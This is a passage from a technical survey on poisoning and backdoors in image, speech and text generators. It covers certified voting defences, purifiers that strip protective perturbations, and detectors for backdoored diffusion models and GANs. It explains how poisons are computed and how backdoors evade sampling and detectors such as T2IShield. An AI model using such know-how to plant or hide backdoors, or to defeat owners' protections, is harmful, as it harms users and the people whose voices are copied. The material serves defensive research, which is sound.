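| 15 | No | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.9% | 4.3 |
| 15 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.9% | 4.0 |
| 100 | No | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.9% | 4.3 |
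| 100 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 5.3% | 3.7 |

These similarities come from a different speaker recognition network than the VoiceBox figures, and its scores are generally much higher. For comparison, Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that identifies erased speakers' references without error and replaces them with someone else's. Its outputs have a similarity of 0.63 to the erased voice, which indicates what two different voices score on this network. Without the penalty, erasing one speaker reduces similarity from 0.88 to 0.77, less than half of the way to a different voice. With the penalty, similarity falls to 0.48, lower than for a different person. Since word errors nearly tripled and quality fell, the model was probably producing damaged speech as well as a different voice.

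The method largely stops working with 100 speakers. The module has to treat their voices differently from hundreds of similar ones, and the penalty also makes it worse at copying the speakers that are kept.

An erased speaker's reference could also lead the model to produce the voice of another erased speaker. For each output, Lertpetchpun and colleagues found the most similar of the other erased speakers. The similarity to that speaker averaged 0.91 with 15 speakers and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100, depending on the method. These averages all exceed 0.86, the threshold at which the network classifies two recordings as the same person, and they conclude that worst-case leakage remains unsolved.

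I think this measure is a poor indicator of leakage. The filter with perfect knowledge never uses an erased speaker's voice, yet it also scores 0.91 and 0.94. With enough speakers on the list, this network will rate almost any voice as similar to one of them. The failure at 100 speakers is clearer from the similarity to the reference itself, which without the penalty was 0.81 for erased speakers and 0.83 for kept ones.

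A realistic filter replaced any reference that scored above 0.86 against a recording of an erased speaker. Similarity then fell to about 0.63 for kept and erased speakers alike, apparently because the filter rejected nearly everybody. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, instead adjust the model's internal activations while it generates speech, which suppresses a chosen voice without retraining. Lertpetchpun and colleagues note that anyone who has downloaded the weights can switch off this kind of safeguard.

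All the StyleTTS 2 results come from one model, one collection of recordings and one speaker recognition network. Nobody listened to the outputs or tried to recover the erased voices. To use such training against poison, a defender would also have to know what the attacker had planted.

### Outvoting the poison

A defender of a classifier can sometimes do without that knowledge. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that leaves the poison in the dataset and limits how much it can affect:

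1. Split the training set into $k$ parts that share no examples. A fixed calculation on each example decides its part. For images, they add up the pixel values and use the remainder after division by $k$.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Give a new input to all $k$ classifiers and report the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result survives about $(n_1-n_2)/2$ poisoned examples.

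Suppose that, of 50 classifiers, 38 vote "stop", 8 vote "go" and 4 vote for other words. Adding 15 examples could at worst make the vote 23 to 23, so the method needs a fixed rule for ties. The result is guaranteed to survive 15 added examples if the rule favours "stop", but only 14 if it favours "go". Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, which can affect two parts, so under either rule the guarantee covers only seven alterations.

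The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, including clean-label poison that no filter would catch. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. The classifiers vote on an image with a trigger as they would on any other input.

However, the method can often tolerate only a small number of poisoned examples. The table shows how many additions or removals it can withstand while still guaranteeing the correct classification of at least half of the test images.

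| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Guaranteed changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% |

The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a defender wants many parts, but each classifier then has fewer examples to learn from. A classifier can learn digits from 20 images. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine changes among 50,000 images, whereas the attack that Tran and colleagues removed with spectral signatures used 500. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several parts in a controlled way, but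 it is also a method for classifiers.

Levine and Feizi get much better results when the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be split into parts. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version tolerates 392 changed labels with 89% accuracy. Both this method and relabelling depend on being able to separate a suspect label from a trusted image.

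### Fifty recordings without a majority

If a defender trains 50 speech generators on separate parts of a dataset and has each read the same sentence, the generators will produce 50 different recordings. Each recording gets one vote, so none has a lead, and the vote guarantees no protection against poisoning, even if the dataset contains no poison. Using the same random seed doesn't help, because the generators have different weights.

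The defender could average the recordings, but 50 voices speaking at slightly different speeds would blur together. It would make more sense to vote on a property such as speed. A program could label each recording "normal speed" or "slow", which turns the problem back into classification. If the vote were 45 to 5 for normal speed, the result would survive 20 poisoned examples. But the system still has to play one of the 45 recordings, and that recording could have a planted property that the program doesn't measure.

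Splitting the data may also fail to isolate the poison. In the earlier example, 300 of the dataset's 800 pictures of dogs were treated with Nightshade. If the dataset were split into 50 parts, each part would have about 16 pictures of dogs, six of them poisoned. Every generator would then learn from a set of dog pictures that was about 37.5% poisoned, the same share as in the full dataset.

### Guarantees for generated text

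Text generators can still produce a majority vote because they choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the training data, train a model on each part and let all the models vote on the first token. Every model then continues from the winning token and votes on the next, because if the models continued from different first words, their later votes would not be comparable. The guarantee for a passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

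They define two guarantees. Stability means that a given number of poisoned examples can't change any token in the passage. Validity means that those examples can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, although they might change the wording in other ways. Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker needs one specific token to win. In the vote of 38 to 8, suppose the harmful token has the remaining 4 votes. Stability holds against at most 15 poisoned examples, but the attacker needs more than 17 to make the harmful token win.

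Their strongest result concerns an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the assistant call a different valid tool. The assistant chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

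With only 150 tools, this task is still close to classification. For free conversation, Ghitu and Wicker trained three language models on examples of preferred answers, split into 20 parts. With the best voting rule, they could guarantee stability for about the first eight tokens against one poisoned example, and for about one token against nine. They could guarantee validity for longer, for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned examples. Letting the models vote on whole phrases is faster, but the votes spread across more candidates as phrases get longer, much as they do with recordings.

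Voting also helped against far more poison than its guarantee covers. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting reduced the attack's success rate against one model from 48.9% to 5.7%. The guarantee covers at most nine or ten poisoned examples, and in this test probably every one of the 20 parts contained some. Voting might also help an image or speech generator in this way, but success against one attack would not guarantee protection against others.

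There appears to be no comparable guarantee for generated images or audio. A speech generator such as Confucius4-TTS produces tokens one after another, so 50 copies could in principle vote on each. But many different tokens can be right at any moment, which would split the vote. If each token covers a twenty-fifth of a second, a guarantee for eight tokens would cover about a third of a second of speech, too little to establish a tone. The networks that turn those tokens into sound would also need protection, and they output continuous values, as diffusion models do. Voting would not work for them because 50 such networks would almost never output exactly the same value.

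## Cleaning perturbed images and recordings before training

Some poisoning attacks make a small change across a whole picture or recording whose caption or transcript is correct. Recaptioning can't fix such a file, so a trainer may try to clean the file itself. This is fairly safe for a classifier, because a clip of "stop" is still a good example of the word even if cleaning slightly alters the speaker's voice. A speech generator learns the voice as well as the word, so it also learns any damage from the cleaning.

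Most of the evidence on cleaning comes from experiments with perturbations that artists and speakers add to their own work to stop others from copying it. In these experiments, the trainer who cleans the files is usually the person the owner wants to stop from copying the work.

### How a perturbation misleads an image generator

Styborski and colleagues tested six poisons on textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object from a few pictures. The method freezes the whole model and trains only the numbers that represent one made-up word. A user can put that word in a prompt to get, for example, a picture of the object on the beach. The poisons could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 256.

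One of the six poisons targets the encoder, as Nightshade does, and moves the encoded picture towards an unrelated image. Another raises the generator's own training loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right] \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le 16/256$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $z_t$ is the perturbed picture after it has been encoded and mixed with noise. The poisoner calculates how each pixel affects the loss and adjusts the picture in 100 small steps. During training, the new word adapts to the perturbation instead of the object.

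Two of the other poisons lower the loss, so the model has less error to learn from. A filter that discards high-loss pictures would probably keep pictures poisoned in these ways.

### Compression, noise and purification

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of these perturbations. The pixel changes cluster near their upper and lower limits before compression, but form a bell curve around zero after strong compression (quality 25). The compressed picture still differs from the original, but the carefully computed error has become more random, so it disrupts the generator's training less.

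Adding noise can also mask a perturbation, but it hides real detail too. Diffusion-based purification adds noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove it and try to recover the detail. The model has learned what ordinary pictures or recordings are like, so it should fill in ordinary detail instead of the perturbation.

Choosing how much noise to add is difficult. *De-AntiFake* (2025) applied purifiers developed for speech classifiers to recordings with protective perturbations. With few diffusion steps, some of the perturbation remained, and with many, the recordings lost detail and became similar to each other. The purifiers also shifted the features from which voice-cloning models identify a speaker. A speech classifier can still recognise the word despite this shift, but a voice-cloning model can't copy the voice accurately.

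### Where in the diffusion steps the poison acts

A trainer can also leave the perturbation in the image and avoid the parts of training where it does the most harm. Styborski and colleagues looked for those parts by measuring how strongly each diffusion step changes the new word.

Most of the word's learning happens at the low to middle noise steps, below about 600 or 700, and almost none happens at either end of the range. At step 0 there is no added noise, so the model's best prediction is zero whatever the picture or the word. Near step 1,000, the model can return its input as its prediction.

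The loss-raising poison uses the same loss, so it also acts mainly at those steps. Training only on steps from 600 upwards avoids much of its effect, and raised the similarity between generated pictures and the real object from 0.10 to 0.21. Starting at step 700 raised it to 0.28, but lowered the score on clean pictures from 0.44 to 0.39, because little of the object is visible under so much noise.

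The poison also affects which parts of the picture the model learns from. Textual inversion mainly reduces the error on the object the pictures share when they are clean, but when they are poisoned, it reduces the error on the object and the background by the same proportion. The perturbation covers the whole picture because the attacker's loss counts every region equally.

### Safe-Zone Training

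Styborski and colleagues combined three countermeasures in a method called Safe-Zone Training:

1. Compress each picture as a JPEG at quality 25.
2. Train only on steps from 500 upwards.
3. Count the loss only on the object and a narrow border around it.

The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \ge 500}\left[\lVert (\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon) \odot M \rVert^2\right],$$

where $c$ is the caption with the new word, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the object and its border and 0 elsewhere. An existing segmentation model draws the mask. The network still receives the whole picture, which matters because blacking out the background in the input worked less well than masking the loss. The border and the lower starting step are compromises too. A tight mask combined with a start at step 600 left the word too little to learn from.

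They tested the method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two datasets, one with 10 objects and one with 101. For each object, they generated 120 pictures and used DINOv2 features to compare them with the clean originals. The scores below are image similarities, not success rates. Even training on clean pictures scores only 0.44 or 0.46, probably because the prompts put the object in new scenes. The poisoned columns are averages over the six poisons.

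| Defence | 10 objects, clean | 10 objects, poisoned | 101 objects, clean | 101 objects, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen (purifier) | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure (purifier) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AdverseCleaner (clean-up tool) | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| JPEG | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Steps from 600 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
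| Loss mask | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and steps from 600 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and loss mask | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Safe-Zone Training recovers all the quality lost to poisoning. On the smaller dataset, it improved the FID from 396 to 278, slightly better than the 285 for undefended training on clean pictures.

The purifiers Regen and PDMPure each fail in one of the two ways that *De-AntiFake* describes for speech. Regen hardly changes the result on clean pictures, but the poison still works. PDMPure gives almost the same score for clean and poisoned pictures, but it damages the result on clean pictures nearly as much as the poison does. It probably removes most of the poison along with the details that identify the object.

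Starting at step 600 does little on average by itself, because it helps against poisons that raise the loss but makes those that lower it slightly more harmful. Adding JPEG compression fixes this, and the combination needs neither a mask nor a second network.

### When cleaning does more harm than the poison

Styborski and colleagues made all their poison with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then tested it on other models. It had almost no effect on SDXL, a larger model, where the average score was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for clean pictures. JPEG compression lowered both scores to 0.22, so compressing the pictures as a precaution would have done much more harm than the poison. Safe-Zone Training did not lower the scores, which were 0.39 on clean pictures and 0.37 on poisoned ones.

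Safe-Zone Training also worked on a rectified-flow version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closer to newer generators. That model learned new objects poorly even from clean pictures, scoring 0.21. Poisoning reduced the score to 0.08, and the defence raised it to 0.22. For LoRA training, the scores were 0.35 on clean pictures, 0.27 on poisoned ones and 0.37 with the defence.

These are all ways of teaching a trained model one new object. A company that trains a generator from scratch on 500,000 captioned pictures has no single object to mask, since it wants the model to learn the background too. It also can't skip the low-noise steps, because the model needs them to learn how to finish a picture. Of the three countermeasures, only compression is easy to use here, but it may teach the model to draw compression artefacts.

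None of the six poisons was designed to counter Safe-Zone Training. An owner who expected it could compute the perturbation for compressed pictures and high steps. This might be difficult because the high steps give the owner a weak signal, for the same reason that they contribute little to learning the new word. Nobody has yet published a test of such a perturbation.

### SafeSpeech: training a voice model to produce noise

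In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a perturbation that speakers can add to recordings before posting them. It is meant to defend against people who fine-tune a text-to-speech model on one person's voice.

The perturbation reduces the difference between the spectrogram of the protected recording and the one that a stand-in model produces, so that training has little error to correct. It also pushes the model's output towards random noise. The speaker doesn't need to know which model somebody will train, because most speech generators learn to match a spectrogram in some form.

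Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-VITS2, an open speech generator, on about 80% of one speaker's recordings. With clean recordings, 24.0% of the words in the generated speech were wrong, and its similarity to the speaker was 0.604. With protected recordings, word errors rose to 99.6% and similarity fell to 0.204, below their threshold of 0.25 for a successful clone. The protection also worked on four models they had not used to compute it.

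The perturbation is audible, however. Eighty listeners rated the protected recordings 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness. In about 98% of their answers, they judged that the protected and original recordings came from the same person.

### One protected speaker among clean ones

A company that trains on many speakers may still get good copies of the unprotected voices when one speaker's clips are protected. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-VITS2 on 738 clips from five speakers, with 108 of the clips coming from one protected speaker. The other four voices came out well, with a word error rate of 16.5% and a similarity of 0.686. For the protected speaker, the word error rate was 108% (it can exceed 100% because speech recognition may detect extra words) and similarity was 0.221.

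Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 616 clean recordings of five new speakers. In speech generated for the protected speaker, the word error rate fell to 37%, but similarity to the speaker's real voice fell further, to 0.126. The generated speech was largely clear again, but the model had not learned the protected voice. They suggest that the new voices had overwritten the old one.

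The SafeSpeech paper argues from these results that its method is not data poisoning, because poisoning degrades a model's performance on other data. That definition is narrower than the usual one, which includes a Nightshade attack on "dog" even if it leaves pictures of cars unharmed. For a trainer, though, the results are useful because they show that protected recordings, at this share of the data, keep the model from learning one voice and apparently do little other harm.

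### E2E-VGuard: changing the transcript as well

Many voice-cloning systems transcribe recordings automatically. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as SafeSpeech, exploits this step. Its perturbation changes the voice features and also causes a speech recognition system to transcribe different words. The trainer then unknowingly pairs the recording with a false transcript, much as a perturbed image can be paired with a false caption from a captioning model.

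One version moves the voice away from the speaker's own, and the other moves it towards a chosen stranger's. On GPT-SoVITS, an open voice-cloning model, they raised word errors from 3.4% to 66% and 95% respectively, and lowered similarity from 0.685 to 0.12 and 0.28. On three commercial services, from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, average similarity fell from 0.689 to 0.203.

Correcting the transcripts removes only part of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues supplied correct ones, word error rates were 40% and 74% for the two versions, and similarity remained at 0.16 and 0.28. A trainer who compares transcripts from several speech recognition systems, as the Confucius4-TTS developers do, might catch the false ones, because each perturbation targets only one system. The trainer would then have reason to drop the recording, which is also what its owner wants.

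Simple cleaning makes the cloned speech clearer without restoring the original voice. In one test on GPT-SoVITS, adding Gaussian noise cut the word error rate from 69% to 44% but raised similarity to the original voice only from 0.07 to 0.13. A neural denoiser cut the word error rate to 23%, with a similarity of 0.24. Playing the recordings through a laptop speaker and re-recording them on a phone left the protection in place, with an average word error rate of 73% and a similarity of 0.07.

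### How well denoisers undo the protection

The developers of these tools have an interest in showing that the protection survives cleaning. Zhang and colleagues describe SafeSpeech as robust, but after they cleaned the recordings with Demucs, a neural denoiser, speaker similarity was 0.284, which is above their own threshold for a successful clone, although the word error rate was still 57%.

In *SpeechShield*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) retested SafeSpeech and AntiFake, an older tool that makes a voice resemble somebody else's. They have a rival tool, so they benefit if these two do poorly. They cleaned protected recordings with five programs, then fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on the cleaned recordings. Each table cell gives word errors, then similarity to the speaker.

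| Cleaning program | AntiFake | SafeSpeech | SpeechShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs v3 | 34%, 0.39 | 51%, 0.30 | 93%, 0.13 |
| MDX23C | 30%, 0.44 | 50%, 0.34 | 92%, 0.14 |
| BS-RoFormer | 30%, 0.48 | 58%, 0.32 | 93%, 0.11 |
| AudioPure | 35%, 0.41 | 66%, 0.28 | 88%, 0.18 |
| PhonePuRe | 25%, 0.51 | 45%, 0.39 | 71%, 0.27 |

AudioPure and PhonePuRe both use diffusion models. PhonePuRe, the purifier from *De-AntiFake*, adds a second stage that uses the speech sounds in the recording to repair distortions caused by purification. It works better than AudioPure against all three tools, which supports the argument that voice cloning needs its own purifiers. PhonePuRe undoes almost all of AntiFake's effect, bringing word errors close to the 24% that Zhang and colleagues measured with clean recordings. It also removes much of SafeSpeech's protection of the voice, but the cloned speech is still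 hard to understand.

SpeechShield withstands denoising better than SafeSpeech because of where it puts the perturbation. Liu and colleagues explain that SafeSpeech adds something like random noise, which denoisers can separate from speech. SpeechShield instead disturbs the harmonics that give a voice its timbre and fills the gaps between them, so a denoiser has difficulty removing the perturbation without also removing the voice.

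That protection makes the speech sound somewhat worse. The signal-to-noise ratio is about −2.5 dB, so the difference from the original recording has about 1.8 times the energy of the speech. Some of this difference may be inaudible, because the method passes the recording through an encoder and decoder that can alter the waveform without changing how it sounds. But a program that predicts listener ratings scored the protected speech 2.12 for naturalness, compared with 3.23 for speech with ordinary random noise. Liu and colleagues' strongest result is therefore for a perturbation that listeners would notice.

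Protection also depends on the type of cloning. With a voice conversion system, which changes the voice in an existing recording, the standard version of SpeechShield left a similarity of 0.79. Adding a loss term that targets speaker features reduced this to 0.19. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) is a newer defence against such systems. Its rejection rate was still between 91% and 99.6% after four simple cleaning operations, including resampling and frequency filtering, but this is weak evidence of how it would fare against a purifier such as PhonePuRe.

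### The case for owners and the case for trainers

A purifier removes the protection that owners added to their own recordings and images, which can leave them open to harm. Zhang and colleagues cite criminals who imitated a German executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer $243,000. An artist may lose commissions to a model that can copy their style.

Owners' position also gets worse over time. They have to choose a perturbation before posting a file and can't change the copies that others have downloaded, while someone who wants to copy the voice can wait for a better purifier. AntiFake dates from 2023, and by 2025 a program could undo most of its effect in Liu and colleagues' test. Publishing such results helps people who copy voices, but it also warns owners not to rely on protection that no longer works. Styborski and colleagues say they hope their work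 will lead to stronger poisons.

Trainers also have legitimate reasons to want clean files. Zhang and colleagues mention disabled people who need speech synthesis, and they require SafeSpeech users to agree not to disrupt beneficial uses. Someone who has lost their voice might have only protected recordings of it. A company may also have bought a dataset in good faith without knowing some files were perturbed, and it can't tell from a perturbation whether the person who added it owned the work.

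A trainer with permission can often ask the owner for the original file, which is better than any purified copy. If the original is unavailable, deleting the perturbed file is usually best for both the trainer and the owner. A detector such as LightShed can find many perturbed pictures, and the SafeSpeech experiment suggests that a large speech model loses little without one speaker. Purification is hardest to justify when the trainer wants that owner's voice or style and the owner has refused.

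### What this means for hostile poison

Some attackers have the same goal as an owner who perturbs their own recordings. A competitor, for example, might perturb a narrator's recordings so that a company can't build a usable voice from them. The SafeSpeech and SpeechShield results apply fairly directly to this kind of sabotage and are discouraging for the company, because even the best purifier left many words wrong. But the damage would probably be obvious as soon as somebody listened to the voice.

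Protective tools need only spoil a generator's output, whereas a hostile poisoner who wants to plant a specific behaviour has to keep the output good, or users will notice. The tools' success rates therefore don't show that a faint perturbation could make a voice sound drowsy when it says a brand name. Nor does the failure of purification against these tools show that such a backdoor would survive it. If a model trained on cleaned recordings still gets half its words wrong, the tool has worked for the recordings' owner, but the same cleaning might completely disrupt a more delicate attack.

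The share of perturbed data also differs. In the textual-inversion tests, every training picture of the object was poisoned, and in the SafeSpeech tests, every recording of the protected speaker was poisoned. An outsider who uploads some of the dog pictures in a large dataset controls only part of what the model learns about dogs. Safe-Zone Training may work better against such an attack than it did in these tests, but no one has measured this.

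Purification also can't help against poison without a perturbation, such as the sleepy "Amazon" recordings or the Nike logo on a boy's shirt.

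## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained image generator

A defender who downloads a finished generator has no training files to clean, so they have to look for the backdoor in the model itself. Two well-known tests from 2019, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, do this for classifiers. Both rely on the classifier's list of labels, so neither works on a generator without changes.

### Two tests that depend on labels

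Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger by trying to build one. For each label $y$ on the list, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that make the classifier $f$ give that label to every input:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(y,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making a classifier label any picture "cat" normally takes a large change, but a few pixels are enough if an attacker has already planted a shortcut to that label. The test therefore compares the mask sizes for all the labels and flags any label whose mask is abnormally small. If nine labels need masks of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

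STRIP checks individual inputs while the classifier is in use. It blends a suspect picture with many clean ones, has the classifier label each blend, and computes the average entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Blending an ordinary picture with random ones makes the predictions uncertain, so the entropy is high (up to 3.3 bits with ten labels). If the picture contains a trigger, almost every blend gets the attacker's label with high confidence, and the entropy is close to zero.

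To run Neural Cleanse on a generator, a defender would need to search separately for every output an attacker might want, and no list of those outputs exists. Some classifier defences also confirm a recovered trigger by adding it to clean images and counting how many labels change. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) points out that this check is impossible for a diffusion model, which has no labels and whose target image the defender doesn't know.

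STRIP treats a change in the output as a sign that the input was clean, but a generator draws a different picture each time it starts from new noise. Pictures from a triggered prompt can also vary, for example if the backdoor only adds a logo.

### Why a million samples can miss a backdoor

The simplest alternative is to generate many pictures and look at them. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, tested this on GANs, an older type of generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. Their attacker chooses one list of 100 numbers as the trigger and makes the GAN produce a devil's face from it, while other inputs still produce handwritten digits.

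The researchers generated a million pictures with each model and measured the squared distance from the devil's face to the closest picture. They also adjusted the input step by step to bring the output as close to the devil's face as possible.

| Model | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 |
| Trained from scratch with the backdoor | 882 | 0.1 |
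| Clean model, retrained | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| Clean model with extra neurons | 1,814 | 816 |

Sampling revealed nothing in the last two models. Rawat and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a generator takes 128 random numbers, and the backdoor affects every input in which all of them are positive. Each number is positive half the time, so the chance that a random input reveals the backdoor is $2^{-128}$, or one in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. At a million samples per second, a defender would need about $10^{25}$ years on average to find it.

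The direct search exposed two of the three backdoored models, but only because the defender already knew what the hidden picture looked like. It failed on the model with extra neurons, perhaps because the new weights gave the search almost no gradient to follow. Inspecting the weights did expose that model, because the extra neurons left large blocks of zeros.

The same attack was harder to find in StyleGAN, a large face generator. Rawat and colleagues hid a stop sign in it with less than a day of computing, while training the model took about 41 days. The weights looked normal, and only the direct search seemed able to find the stop sign. The researchers also hid a drum sound in a generator of piano clips, so these backdoors are not limited to images.

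An attacker who can only add training data can't hide a target this well. If devil's faces make up 10% of the training set, a GAN should draw one about 10% of the time, and the chance of seeing none in 100 samples is 0.003%. Rawat and colleagues needed at least this much poison to reproduce the face reasonably well. With a text-to-image model, the tester also has to try the right caption. The patch that Pan and colleagues planted appears in most pictures of garbage trucks, but a tester who never asks for a garbage truck won't see it.

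### Recovering a trigger from the noise

Some backdoors in diffusion models also put the trigger in the random input. In the BadDiffusion attack, the attacker adds a pattern $r$, such as a grey box, to the starting noise. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel, and the pattern shifts that average to $r$. The attacker trains the model to carry a related shift through the denoising steps until the model produces a picture the attacker chose.

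An and colleagues' method, Elijah, searches for a pattern $\tau$ that causes such a shift. At the noisiest step, $T$, it minimises

$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert,$$

where $M$ is the model's noise prediction and $\lambda$ is set to 0.5. This search needs neither a label nor the target picture. It also returns a pattern for a clean model, so Elijah adds the pattern to many noise samples and examines the resulting pictures. A backdoored model should draw nearly the same picture each time, whereas a clean one tends to produce varied, poor-quality images. An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks, and report detection accuracy close to 100%.

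*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in Elijah. Elijah assumes the attacker wants one picture, but an attack called TrojDiff can produce many different ones. Its fixed value of $\lambda$ is also a compromise, because the size of the shift in the model's prediction depends on the attack. Near the noisiest step, the shift is about the size of the trigger in BadDiffusion and zero in TrojDiff.

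TERD avoids having to guess this size. It adds the same trial trigger to two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and compares the model's errors on the resulting inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\big\lVert \left(F(x_1)-\epsilon_1\right) - \left(F(x_2)-\epsilon_2\right) \big\rVert - \lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

Here $F$ is the model's noise prediction. With the true trigger, both errors contain the same unknown shift, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The last term stops the search from settling on an empty trigger. TERD first runs this search near the noisiest step, where the unknown target picture hardly matters, and then refines the result with a short run of the generator.

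A defender who has the trigger can check whether a given noise sample contains it. Mo and colleagues report that TERD made no errors in these tests, and Lin and colleagues found the same for the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks. This is plausible because small shifts in many pixels add up. If a trigger shifts 100 pixel values by one standard deviation each, the centres of the clean and triggered noise lie ten standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would misclassify about one sample in 3.5 million.

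These attacks are useful only to someone who can influence the starting noise. If a service draws its own noise, users cannot add a grey box. However, Rawat and colleagues warn that an attacker might guess the random seed, or publish a model with sample code that sets the seed to a fixed value.

Mo and colleagues left out attacks that use prompts or poisoned training sets, arguing that such attacks are easy to defeat by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the model. A person inspecting the model would notice a patch on every garbage truck, but might not notice presidents wearing red ties too often. Attacks that use prompts have also proved much harder to detect than Mo and colleagues suggest.

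### Attention maps, stable outputs and neuron activations

When an image generator follows a prompt, its cross-attention layers compute a map for each word, showing which parts of the picture that word influences. In a normal picture of a dog on a sofa, the maps for "dog" and "sofa" highlight different areas. With some backdoors, the trigger overrides the whole prompt and all the maps look alike. T2IShield flags prompts with this pattern by measuring how far the maps $M_i$ of the $L$ words lie from their average $\bar M$:

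$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M_i - \bar M \rVert_F$$

A prompt is suspicious if $F$ falls below a threshold. Lin and colleagues saw the pattern in a version of VillanDiffusion that produces a fixed image when the prompt contains "latte coffee". They didn't see it in EvilEdit, which replaces a dog with a cat and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. In that case, the map for "dog" covers the cat. They suggest that a finer test could look for such mismatches.

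An attacker can also hide the pattern deliberately. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) retrained only 18 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million parameters, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. T2IShield averages the maps from all parts of the network, so the many normal maps hide the few abnormal ones.

UFID is the closest counterpart to STRIP. It makes small changes to the input, generates several pictures and flags the input if the pictures hardly differ. UFID needs only the pictures, so a defender can use it without access to the model's weights. NaviT2I needs access to the model's internals because it measures how much each word changes the neuron activations in the early denoising steps, and looks for a word with an abnormal effect.

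In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these three defences on earlier attacks and on their own attack. The table shows the percentage of prompts each defence flagged.

| Attack | How it works | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Produces a fixed picture | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% |
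| Rickrolling | Retrains the text encoder to react to an unusual character | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% |
| Personalization | Teaches a word or phrase the wrong object | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% |
| BadT2I | Fine-tunes the image network to react to a trigger | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% |
| EvilEdit | Edits the attention weights | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| IBA | Reacts to a sentence structure | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% |
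| Semantic attack | Reacts to a described scene | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% |

All three do well against VillanDiffusion, which most resembles a classifier backdoor because every triggered prompt gives the same output. UFID is much weaker when the attacker changes only part of the picture and the rest can still vary. NaviT2I catches most of the attacks that use an odd word or character but misses EvilEdit.

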